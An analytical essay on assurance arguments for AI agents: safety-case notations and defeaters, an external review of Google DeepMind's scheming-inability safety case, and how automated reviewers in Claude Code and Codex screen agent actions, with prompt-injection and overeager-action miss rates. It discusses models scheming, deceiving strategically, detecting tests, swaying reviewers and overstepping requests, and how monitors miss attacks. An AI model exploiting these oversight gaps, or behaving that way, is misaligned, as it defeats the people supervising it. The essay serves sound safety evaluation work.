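Road safety researchers can compare driverless cars with human drivers because both drive miles, and governments have counted human crashes for decades. Even so, Kusano and colleagues had to correct for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. Agents have no comparable unit, since one action might rename a file and the next might empty a bank account. Good baselines for the person the agent replaces are also rare, and the plumbing firm probably doesn't know how often its last bookkeeper paid an invoice twice.

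An agent's conditions of use are also harder to define. A company can limit a driverless car to certain streets, speeds and weather, and the DMV can check that the car stays within those limits. A user can connect an agent to a new service in a minute and give it a task that no tester imagined.

In some ways agents are easier to test. Thousands of copies can work in simulated environments without endangering anyone, and most agents can stop when they are unsure, whereas a car may first have to get out of traffic. But a capable model might detect a test and behave better during it, which isn't a serious concern with a car's software.

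The largest difference from driverless cars is that agents face attackers who adapt. Most people on the road try to avoid crashes, but a fraudster who learns that nobody reviews the plumbing firm's payments any more has a new reason to target it. Removing review could therefore increase the number of attacks, and tests with approval off can't predict that increase. The list of approved payees is a better safeguard because its protection doesn't depend on how many attacks there are.

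## How can an assurance argument expose its reliance on human review?

The plumbing firm's three-line argument could leave out the owner because prose doesn't show where a premise is missing. Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams instead, with a separate shape for each claim, assumption and piece of evidence. They call such an argument an assurance case, or a safety case if it is about safety.

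### Two notations

Researchers at the University of York created Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six main elements. For the plumbing firm, the top goal, or claim, might be "the agent's payment errors do little harm". A strategy explains how the author breaks that goal into smaller ones, perhaps one for each kind of error. Each smaller goal eventually rests on a solution, a reference to evidence such as a trial report.

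The other three elements sit beside the goals and strategies. A context tells the reader how to interpret a claim, and a justification gives the author's reason for making it. An assumption is "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement".

A context or assumption attached to a goal also applies to everything that supports that goal. If the author attaches "the owner reads every payment" to the top goal, it covers every branch below, including one somebody adds a year later for a kind of payment the owner never sees.

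The other common notation, Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), has fewer parts. An argument node connects a claim to the lower claims or evidence that support it, and a side-claim can state the warrant, which is why the support is good enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a company promises to take an AI system offline within seven days of a new type of cyberattack. Monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and they shut the system down within one more. This adds up to seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the last one ends. A side-claim states this assumption so that a reviewer can question it.

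| | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim |
| Reasoning | Strategy | Argument |
| Evidence | Solution | Evidence |
| Warrant | Strategy, sometimes with a justification | Side-claim |
| Assumption | Assumption | Side-claim, or a claim marked as an assumption |
| Context | Context | No separate element |

### How "context" can hide a premise

Graydon (2014) showed in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* that people can read a GSN context in several ways. Suppose an author places "control system definition" beside the claim that a control system is safe. This could mean that the system in use matches the definition, or it could just identify which system the argument is about, or point to a document the reader may want to consult. Tim Kelly, who wrote one of the first GSN specifications, suggested a fourth reading to Graydon, in which the lower claims inherit the understanding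 that the context creates rather than the information itself.

A hazard list cited as context can be read as a claim that the list is complete, which could be false, or as an explanation of the term "hazard list", which makes no such claim. Graydon describes two reviewers who check different parts of a large argument that cites such a list. One reads the context as an explanation and sees nothing to check. The other assumes that somebody has already checked that the list is complete. Neither checks it, so the system could go into service with a serious hazard missing from the list.

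One reviewer could likewise read the context "operating mode: the owner supervises payments" as a description of the product, while another reads it as an established fact about the owner.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that authors sometimes use a context where an assumption would be more appropriate, but its 2021 standard still allows a context to contain a statement. Graydon would allow contexts only to explain terms. Under that rule, a context could define "approval mode" as the setting in which the software holds each payment until the owner answers, but the claim that the owner catches wrong payments would have to go somewhere a reviewer would check it.

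### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

Moving the premise into an assumption makes it visible but provides no evidence for it. Assurance 2.0, a method that builds on CAE, is more demanding. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) say a case should justify "indefeasible confidence", which means its author must be confident both that the top claim is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change that judgement.

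Anyone who doubts part of the case attaches a defeater to that part, which is a specific doubt that would undermine it if true. The author then investigates. If the doubt is wrong, the author refutes it and keeps the reasoning on record. If it is right, the author must change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept a residual risk small enough to tolerate. Until someone resolves the doubt, the doubted part and every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim, count as unsupported.

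Under these rules, a claim with nothing beneath it counts as unsupported, but it counts as true if the author marks it as an assumption and justifies it. An author could therefore complete the firm's case by marking "the owner catches wrong payments" as an assumption and justifying it with a sentence about how careful she is. Adding a defeater against that assumption would make the case incomplete again.

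Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater, and each could apply to the owner:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself. For example, she approved a wrong payment last month.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Perhaps the trial log records her approvals but not whether she opened the invoices.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. She may have caught every error in a test because she knew it was a test.

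In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues write defeaters as sentences that begin with "unless". For instance, a drone's battery is adequate for a mission unless the pilot miscalculates the mission's duration. Their classification, built from a small set of published safety arguments and their own work on drones, includes human errors and monitoring failures.

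### A procedure for the plumbing firm

The steps below combine these methods, and a small firm could follow them on paper:

1. Trace each path from an error to harm.
2. Mark every barrier that needs a person.
3. Suppose nobody looks, and see which claims no longer follow.
4. Write the premise in terms that somebody could test.
5. Attach a defeater, the evidence, and a signal that would show the premise has lapsed.
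6. Restate the claim to match the evidence, or withdraw it.

The search has to begin with the paths to harm because a hidden premise has no box in the diagram. For the firm's agent, three of the paths might look like this:

| Path to harm | What could stop it | People it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an invoice twice | Review before payment, or a supplier who returns the money | The owner, or the supplier's bookkeeper |
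| The agent pays a fraudster | The model ignores the planted instruction, or review before payment | The owner, for the review |
| The agent emails one customer's prices to another | The model chooses the right recipient | None |

The table shows that part of the protection against duplicate payments comes from a stranger at another company, and that nobody checks the emails. The statement "the owner supervises the agent" would hide both facts.

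If nobody reviews the agent's payments, the firm loses $8,300 a month, but a diagram that supports "the agent's payment errors do little harm" with only the clean trial looks as sound as before. This mismatch indicates a hidden premise that someone reviews the payments. If a claim is still true without review, and the diagram still supports it, the author can leave the reviewer out of the argument.

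"Users supervise the agent" is a poor way to write the premise because almost any behaviour would satisfy it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group lists words, including "effective", "normal", "often" and "timely", that are essentially meaningless until the author defines them in verifiable terms, and "supervise" could be added to that list.

| | What "users supervise the agent" leaves open | Testable wording |
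|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which actions they see | The software holds every payment until the owner answers, and shows her the payee, account number, amount and invoice |
| Catch rate | How many errors they stop | She refuses at least 88% of wrong payments of each kind |
| Time available | Whether they can act soon enough | She has until the end of the next working day to answer, and sets aside 15 minutes a day |
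| Authority to stop | What happens when they object | Her refusal cancels the payment, and the agent can't resubmit it without telling her |
| Conditions of validity | When the statement applies | Approval mode is on, she is at work, and there are no more than 25 payments a day |

The 88% comes from the amount the firm can afford to lose. If the owner sets this at $1,000 a month, review has to prevent $7,300 of the $8,300. An 88% success rate is already close to the 90% HSE typically assumes for an operator in a well-designed system. The firm makes about 20 payments each working day, and reviewing them would take her 11 minutes at the pace of the best-informed volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

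Time is a bigger problem when the agent doesn't wait for an answer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes a table of defeaters, one of which is that AI may act faster than oversight can respond. This defeater is marked as high in severity and unresolved.

For recording a doubt, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form. They had noticed that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives nobody anything to investigate. Their form asks what the doubt affects, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it arises, and how people will monitor or reduce it. A shortened card for the plumbing firm might read:

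| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The owner refuses at least 88% of wrong payments of each kind |
| Defeater | Unless she approves payments without checking them against the invoices |
| When it might arise | At the end of the month, or after a long run without errors |
| Evidence needed | Her results on planted wrong payments |
| Signal of lapse | She misses several planted errors, or approves ten payments within a minute |
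| Residual risk | Payments that match the invoice but are still wrong, such as a disputed bill |
| Status | Open |

If the reviewer catches all 24 planted errors of one kind, the firm can be 95% confident that her catch rate for that kind is above 88%. If she misses one, the firm would need 38 planted errors to support the same claim. This assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones and that her chance of catching one doesn't depend on whether she caught the others. Planting all 24 in one month might keep her more alert than usual. At two a month the test would take a year, and the firm should probably not rely on the 88% figure in the meantime.

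Approval times take less effort to collect, but they can only reveal inadequate review. A reviewer who approves ten invoices in a minute can't have read them properly, but she could take an hour and still not have done so.

Some changes to the premise will be deliberate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers use an agent's performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements. A firm that does this changes the coverage its safety argument relied on, so the card should require somebody to reopen the defeater first.

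If the owner catches only 15 of the 24 planted errors of each kind, expected losses with review are about $3,100 a month, more than three times what she said the firm could afford. The firm could honestly publish that figure as its new claim, but the agent would still be unacceptable. It could add the list of approved payees and a program that rejects a second payment for the same invoice, and then build a new argument on those. Otherwise, it should withdraw the claim and stop the agent from making payments.

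### Which premise matters most?

Sensitivity analysis can help an author who finds a dozen premises decide which to test first. The author changes one premise at a time, holds the others fixed, and records how much the top claim changes.

Suppose the firm adds both safeguards. The payee list blocks 95% of payments to fraudsters, and the rest get through because the owner sometimes adds a new account without phoning the supplier. The duplicate check blocks 90% of repeat payments. The owner still reviews every payment and stops 60% of the wrong ones that reach her. If the misses are independent, the expected losses are:

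| What fails | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $202 |
| The owner's review of payments | $505 |
| The duplicate check | $850 |
| The payee list | $2,672 |
| The owner's review and her phone calls to new suppliers | $6,680 |

When each safeguard is tested alone, the owner's review matters least, and the firm could drop it and stay under $1,000. But the payee list also depends on her. If she is too busy to read payments, she may also be too busy to phone new suppliers, and the list stops no fraud if she adds any account the agent suggests. The author should therefore also test what happens when each *person* fails, by switching off all the safeguards that depend on that person together.

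The ranking also depends on guesses about the other safeguards. If the payee list blocked only half the fraud, removing the owner's review would increase losses more than removing either of the other safeguards. An author should repeat the analysis with pessimistic numbers before deciding that a premise is unimportant.

Barrett and colleagues use confidence in the top claim, rather than money, as their measure. In their seven-day example, the top claim depends on seven separate judgements, so the company would need to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the claim. If it were only 60% sure that staff would shut the system down in time, its confidence in the top claim couldn't exceed 60%, however good the rest of the evidence was. They suggest that developers choose which defeaters to investigate first based on how much each could reduce confidence, how likely it is to be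 right, and how much work it would take to settle.

Such percentages are much better for comparing premises than for deciding whether a system is safe. The simple calculation treats the judgements as independent, although several may depend on the same staff or budget. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed putting numbers on confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) has since proposed a new method, so specialists have not settled the question.

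### Endless lists and tidy diagrams

One could object that somebody can always think of another assumption to list, such as that the owner won't fall ill, misread a digit or take a bribe. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues complain in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that authors often include anything that might affect safety, which produces rambling arguments that bury the important parts.

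Defenders of these methods accept that a complete list is impossible. Rushby notes in *Indefeasible Assurance* that knowing an argument is true would require omniscience, so he treats the absence of unanswered defeaters as a standard for justified belief. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says that a critic can in theory always raise another doubt about an inductive argument, and advises reviewers to use judgement.

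For human review, the list can be fairly short because it only needs to include people who could stop an error from causing harm. The author can leave out anyone whose failure would leave losses within the limit. One card might be enough for a nine-person firm. The list will still miss any path to harm that nobody has imagined, and a limit on total payments would help more with that than a longer list.

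The other objection is that a tidy diagram can make a weak argument look strong. Hawkins and colleagues themselves say that drawing an argument clearly doesn't make it a good one. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that safety cases for advanced AI could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They criticise one published example for supporting a claim directly with evidence, without an argument to connect the two. Defeaters can also make a weak argument look strong. Gohar and colleagues describe "defeater hacking", in which an author answers many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones.

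This objection seems largely right about any diagram that only its authors have examined. A box labelled "owner reviews 100% of payments" doesn't show how many errors she catches, even though it looks more rigorous than the firm's original three lines. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outside critics to find flaws, and mention an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. Outsiders can also ask for the results that support a box's claim. When reviewers did this with Google DeepMind's safety case, they objected that its standard of human oversight was "asserted, not demonstrated".

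## What did reviewers find when they examined a published safety case?

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Researchers call this an inability argument. A control argument instead assumes that the model might try to do harm and relies on safeguards to stop it.

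An inability argument shouldn't need anyone to supervise the model, but one step of this argument does.

### How the argument came to need oversight

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which six reviewers published in April 2026, the argument has two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both "top human-level" stealth and basic situational awareness.
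2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth here means the ability to evade oversight, and situational awareness means the ability to work out and use details of the setting the model runs in. Phuong and colleagues supported the second step with test results. For the stealth requirement in the first step, they relied on a comparison with employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people.

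The pass mark for the stealth tests therefore depends on oversight. If a company watches its AI less closely than its staff, the model could do severe harm with less stealth than the tests look for, or with none if nobody monitors it effectively. A low score would then no longer show that the model is safe.

This premise covers more than pre-execution review, because employees also answer to managers and auditors and can be fired. But at a software company, much of the protection against sabotage comes from people checking code before it goes into use.

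Phuong and colleagues stated the premise openly in their diagram, which includes the claim that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". But their headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", mentions neither oversight nor scheming. The reviewers believe Phuong and colleagues chose this broad wording deliberately, because they assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. A reader who saw only the headline claim would take it as a fact about the model, but it is partly a claim about how well Google's staff supervise the model.

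### The original authors' doubts and scope

The reviewers list 20 defeaters, and mark ten of them as doubts that Google DeepMind had already raised. Five of those ten concern the comparison with employees:

- A model might have superhuman skill in an area such as coding, and do harm without triggering oversight.
- It might act faster than people can respond.
- It might have more opportunities to do harm than an employee has.
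- People might oversee AI less well than they oversee staff, especially if they have to review large volumes of AI-written code.
- Commercial pressure might lead a developer to provide weaker oversight.

Phuong and colleagues called these doubts important but expected the case to hold for the near future, which they defined as immediate successor models within four months. The reviewers praised them for being unusually open about the argument's weak points, but objected that the paper neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

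The paper's text also makes a weaker claim than its headline. It covers only severe harm from scheming by a model used inside the company, and its abstract uses "almost certainly incapable" instead of "could not". The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its capability levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". It seems fair to read the paper mainly as research into how to build this kind of safety argument.

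However, the company also drew on this work when it assessed its products, citing the paper in the published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety results. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy the model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report, listed deception among the areas tested and concluded that the model hadn't reached any critical capability level and was "therefore unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm".

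The argument played a larger part in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Outside testers had found that the newer model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company's experts accepted that this could happen in real use but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was "insufficiently capable of stealth and situational awareness". In the report, the company called its approach exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

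That conclusion seems to go further than the original argument supports. Phuong and colleagues had assumed oversight inside Google, but Gemini 3 Pro was being released to customers, who might supervise it much less.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) includes a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. Before releasing a model that reaches this level, or using it internally in high-risk ways, the company must judge either that its safeguards are good enough or that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. A model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities required". That acceptance doesn't depend on a separate check of how well people oversee the model.

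### Five objections to the oversight premise

The six reviewers, led by Stephen Barrett, each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0 and set out to show that the system was unsafe, in order to counter the confirmation bias of people reviewing their own work.

The six reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. Phuong clarified the intended headline claim before the project began, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. The published review doesn't include a response from the company. Unlike METR in its review of Anthropic's report, the reviewers worked mainly from public documents, so some of what they found missing may exist inside Google. They also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which is stricter than the standard for a research paper.

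Their counter-case against the oversight premise has five grounds:

1. **The paper doesn't specify the oversight.** It doesn't say who reviews the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly. It isn't even clear whether "internal deployment" means Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
2. **It doesn't demonstrate that oversight of people works.** The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion.
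3. **AI differs from employees.** It can work faster and on a larger scale, and many copies can fail in the same way.
4. **Oversight of AI will probably be weaker in practice.** Review capacity is unlikely to grow as fast as the model's output, and people check less as they come to trust it.
5. **Human oversight fails in predictable ways.** Reviewers get tired of alerts, work under time pressure and defer to the machine.

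The third and fourth grounds largely develop doubts that Phuong and colleagues raised themselves. The first ground is probably the most damaging, because nobody can gather evidence about oversight that the paper doesn't describe.

The fifth has good support elsewhere. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of decades of research on automation, argues that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The low catch rates for approval prompts are consistent with this. The reviewers also cite a Google DeepMind test in which models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. But none of this evidence measures oversight at Google, where a change to an important product might pass through several checks.

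The reviewers add that AI may help write the monitoring and testing software that later oversees AI. The oversight would then no longer be independent of the AI it is meant to check.

### Do the counterexamples show that the premise is false?

For the second ground, the reviewers cite three disasters at companies with ordinary oversight. They describe two in detail and only name the third, a trading scandal at the French bank Société Générale. Because Phuong and colleagues hadn't defined "severe harm", the reviewers counted a single incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

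| Incident | What happened | Loss | Above $1 billion? | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems | An estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone | Yes | No |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Faulty trading software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes | More than $460 million | No | No |
| Société Générale, 2008 | A trader built up and hid huge unauthorised positions | About €4.9 billion | Yes | Yes |

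Knight Capital falls well short of the reviewers' threshold, so it isn't a counterexample to the premise as they define it. CrowdStrike is a counterexample, because one accident of that size refutes the premise if it means that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm at all.

But Phuong and colleagues were writing about sabotage. CrowdStrike's failure shows that one bad change can get through a company's controls and do enormous damage, and a saboteur might make a change that looks just as innocent. It doesn't show how often ordinary oversight stops people who are trying to do harm. The Société Générale case is much more relevant, since the trader acted deliberately and concealed it. But Phuong and colleagues made an exception for the most skilled people, and without a definition of "top human-level" stealth, nobody can say whether he was one of them.

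The threshold for severe harm also matters. In an earlier paper, Google DeepMind described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact line for society to draw. A bank's trading loss probably wouldn't qualify, and CrowdStrike's outage might not either.

The counterexamples therefore disprove the premise as worded in the diagram, at least under the reviewers' threshold, but leave the narrower premise about sabotage unproven. The reviewers say their counterexamples are meant to show only that the argument doesn't justify its conclusion, not that severe harm will occur. Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have been incapable of severe harm.

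Like the crash records of cars with safety drivers, the historical record also doesn't show what prevented harm. According to guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, an insider needs capability, opportunity and motivation to do harm. Most employees have no wish to sabotage their employer, and those who do may fear prison. A company with few disasters could therefore have excellent oversight or simply decent staff. The safety case is about what would happen if the model *was* misaligned, so it can't rely on the good intentions that helped prevent disasters among human employees.

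### RobotCorp inherits the argument

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026, describes a team's attempt to reuse the argument. The team invented a company, RobotCorp, that wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots, which work alongside people in places such as car factories. Barrett and Robin Bloomfield worked on both this exercise and the earlier review, so the exercise doesn't independently confirm the review's findings.

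In other industries, a firm that buys a component can often build on the supplier's safety case. The RobotCorp team found that it couldn't do this with Google DeepMind's. The case had unresolved doubts, and RobotCorp could tolerate far less harm, with no deaths and a loss of no more than $10 million. The argument also relied on Google's oversight, which Google doesn't sell with the model, so the team concluded that the supposed inability case was a control case.

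The plumbing firm would have the same problem if it relied on a developer's safety claim that assumed the developer's own staff were watching. The RobotCorp team recommends that developers write safety cases for customers that state the conditions under which each claim holds and what the customer has to do.

### Replacing the warrant with a number

RobotCorp's first draft inherited the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as it does on people. The team withdrew this assumption because it contained no quantity, so no measurement could count against it. They reasoned that an argument that can't be proven wrong gives no protection. They kept the original text in the document as a record.

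One could try to make the warrant measurable, for example by planting the same faults in human-written and AI-written code and comparing how many faults reviewers catch in each. But even identical results would show only that the two kinds of oversight are equally good, and both could be poor.

The team now claims that RobotCorp's checks will stop at least a set share, E, of harmful changes before they enter the product's code, without raising more false alarms than its developers can handle. Testers would measure E by planting harmful changes. The team assumes an opponent who codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and knows how the review process works, but can't alter the checking tools or their records.

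Every change has to pass these checks, so coverage no longer depends on what a reviewer chooses to read. Several automated tools examine the code, and two people review any change that affects safety. Neither the engineer who gave the agent the task nor the agent's explanation may influence the first reading. If a harmful change still gets through, physical limits on the robots are meant to prevent injury.

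The claim applies only to a specified model version, set of permissions and scaffold (the software around the model). If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but can't merge it until the checks have passed their tests again. This works only if RobotCorp learns of every change, including any that Google makes to the model.

The team reconsidered ten doubts about oversight under the new claim. It cancelled four because they disputed that a human reviewer can outsmart the agent, which the argument no longer assumes. It should have kept at least one of the four, the doubt that the agent's descriptions of its changes might sway reviewers, because the same safety case lists a very similar doubt elsewhere as an unresolved problem.

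### The evidence still to come

The team hasn't given E a value. It allows a probability of 1 in 40,000 that scheming leads to unacceptable harm over three months. Suppose the agent makes one harmful change in that time, and the robots' physical limits fail to contain such a change one time in 1,000. If the two layers fail independently, the checks could miss at most one harmful change in 40, so E would have to be at least 97.5%. To be 95% confident of that, testers would have to plant 119 harmful changes, and the checks would have to stop them all. If the physical limits failed one time in 100, E would have to be at least 99.75%, and testers would have to plant about 1,200.

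Both figures are well above HSE's usual 90% for a human operator, so RobotCorp couldn't reach them by relying on one careful reviewer.

All the evidence listed for the new checks is marked "To be gathered". It includes a trial to find out whether reviewers catch more faults when they can't see the agent's explanation, and whether they catch fewer as they work through more changes. The team also admits that its overall target, a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months, isn't derived from anything.

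The new claim is therefore no better supported than the old one so far, but RobotCorp could find out whether it is true. The team changed the decision to match, so RobotCorp's head of product development now has to decide only whether to keep paying for controls and tests that might one day justify deploying the agent, not whether to deploy it.

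## Can an automated reviewer take the person's place?

A developer that removes approval prompts usually puts an automated reviewer in their place. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and people blocked 13.6%. That result supports the switch, but Anthropic chose the commands. In other tests, the same product has let through between about 6% and 81% of dangerous actions, depending largely on what the people running the tests counted as dangerous and whether the actions reached the reviewer.

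### How auto mode works

In Claude Code's auto mode, many actions skip the reviewer. Anthropic's documentation gives a fixed order of steps, and the first one that applies settles what happens:

1. The user's own rules allow some actions, refuse others and send others to the user.
2. Claude can read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. A few protected locations, such as Claude's own settings, are exceptions.
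3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and network requests.

A broad permission rule at the first step could let almost every action bypass the reviewer. Auto mode therefore suspends rules that would let any code run, such as blanket permission for Python, though Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

Separate software scans web pages and files before the agent reads them and attaches a warning if it finds text that seems intended to redirect the agent. The agent still receives the text and may follow it, in which case the reviewer has to catch the resulting action.

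The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second considers the same material again and reasons step by step. The second stage can release an action but can't flag one that has already passed, so it trades fewer false alarms for more misses. Anthropic measured the trade in March 2026:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
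|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data outside missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks in every 10,000 ordinary actions but more than doubles the misses. This is probably the right choice for a programming tool, since people who get constant false alarms tend to switch the checks off. A firm whose agent makes payments might well choose differently.

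The reviewer receives the user's messages, a file of standing instructions for the project, and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and withholds tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. When the reviewer received only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

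Anthropic has since restored some of the missing information. When a command would discard unsaved changes to code, Claude Code first checks whether there are any and tells the reviewer. Newer versions also block a forced deletion if its target came only from an earlier command's output, because the reviewer can't tell what would be deleted. The agent can try again with the exact location in the command. With an approval prompt, the user would have to notice that the target was unclear.

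### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's Auto-review, for its programming agent Codex, examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. In the company's illustrative snapshot, it examined 720 of 10,000 actions and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. The user therefore answered three prompts instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the work and on how the user has set up the sandbox.

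OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as another Codex agent that has a narrower job and reads a compact transcript. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish tasks, which creates pressure to treat approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer isn't under that pressure because it has no task to finish.

The sandbox limits damage, but the user's project may be inside it. Auto mode can also run in a sandbox but doesn't require one. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI adds a network policy for its own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Much of the protection in that setup comes from fixed limits, so the reviewer's error rate matters less than it would for an agent with open access.

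### Tests with attacks

In April, OpenAI reported that Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving hostile code, stolen secrets or uploads to outsiders. When the company included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the rate fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. They may be right, but the result then depends on how serious the company thinks an action must be before the reviewer should deny it.

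Anthropic brought in outside testers before making auto mode the default in August. Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, then tested the reviewer again after Anthropic strengthened it. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

That figure covers both the attacks Anthropic had seen and a second set it hadn't. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 12% of this set too, the new version's miss rate would be roughly 8%, so the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic warns that the 7% shouldn't be taken as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

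Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, against Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand.

| Configuration | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| Three Claude models with auto mode | 0 of 720 |

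The zero is impressive, but it is weak evidence about the reviewer because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. If the 0.09% covers the same three models at 720 attempts each, only about two of 2,160 attacks succeeded without auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. OpenAI's configuration did worse overall, but Auto-review mode reduced successful attacks by more than two thirds. The test can't show how much of that reduction came from the reviewer and how much from the sandbox.

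The ten repetitions of each scenario aren't independent either. Finding no successful attacks in 72 scenarios is still compatible with attacks succeeding in about 4% of such scenarios. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and used its own browser connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published the comparison, and Anthropic says the newer version could change the results.

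Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result. On August 27, Willison (2026) reported that a security researcher had bypassed auto mode, and agreed with the researcher that agents exposed to attackers need a sandbox. He later accepted that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, so it doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' test, but it does show that resistance to one kind of attack doesn't establish security in general.

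### Tests without an attacker

The 17% miss rate is for cases where an agent oversteps while trying to help, which is probably the more common problem at a firm like the plumbing supplier. The rate is based on only 52 cases, of which about nine were missed, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The 52 cases also depend on human review, because they include only overeager actions that someone refused or flagged. Some of the actions left out may be hard for software to notice too, so the 17% could be too low.

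OpenAI's usability test similarly depends on users' decisions. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which shows that it rarely obstructs users. But a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, and if users approve by habit, agreeing with them isn't evidence of good judgement. A separate safety test, in which Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, is better evidence, though real cases may be less clear-cut.

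For evidence from real use, Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data.

These are shares of *flagged* sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of each kind its systems flagged. Suppose six of 1,000 manual sessions and six of 1,000 auto mode sessions involve serious harm. If the systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Auto mode sessions might attract more flags because they run longer, though longer sessions also have more chances to go wrong. The result is some evidence that auto mode is safer, but not strong evidence.

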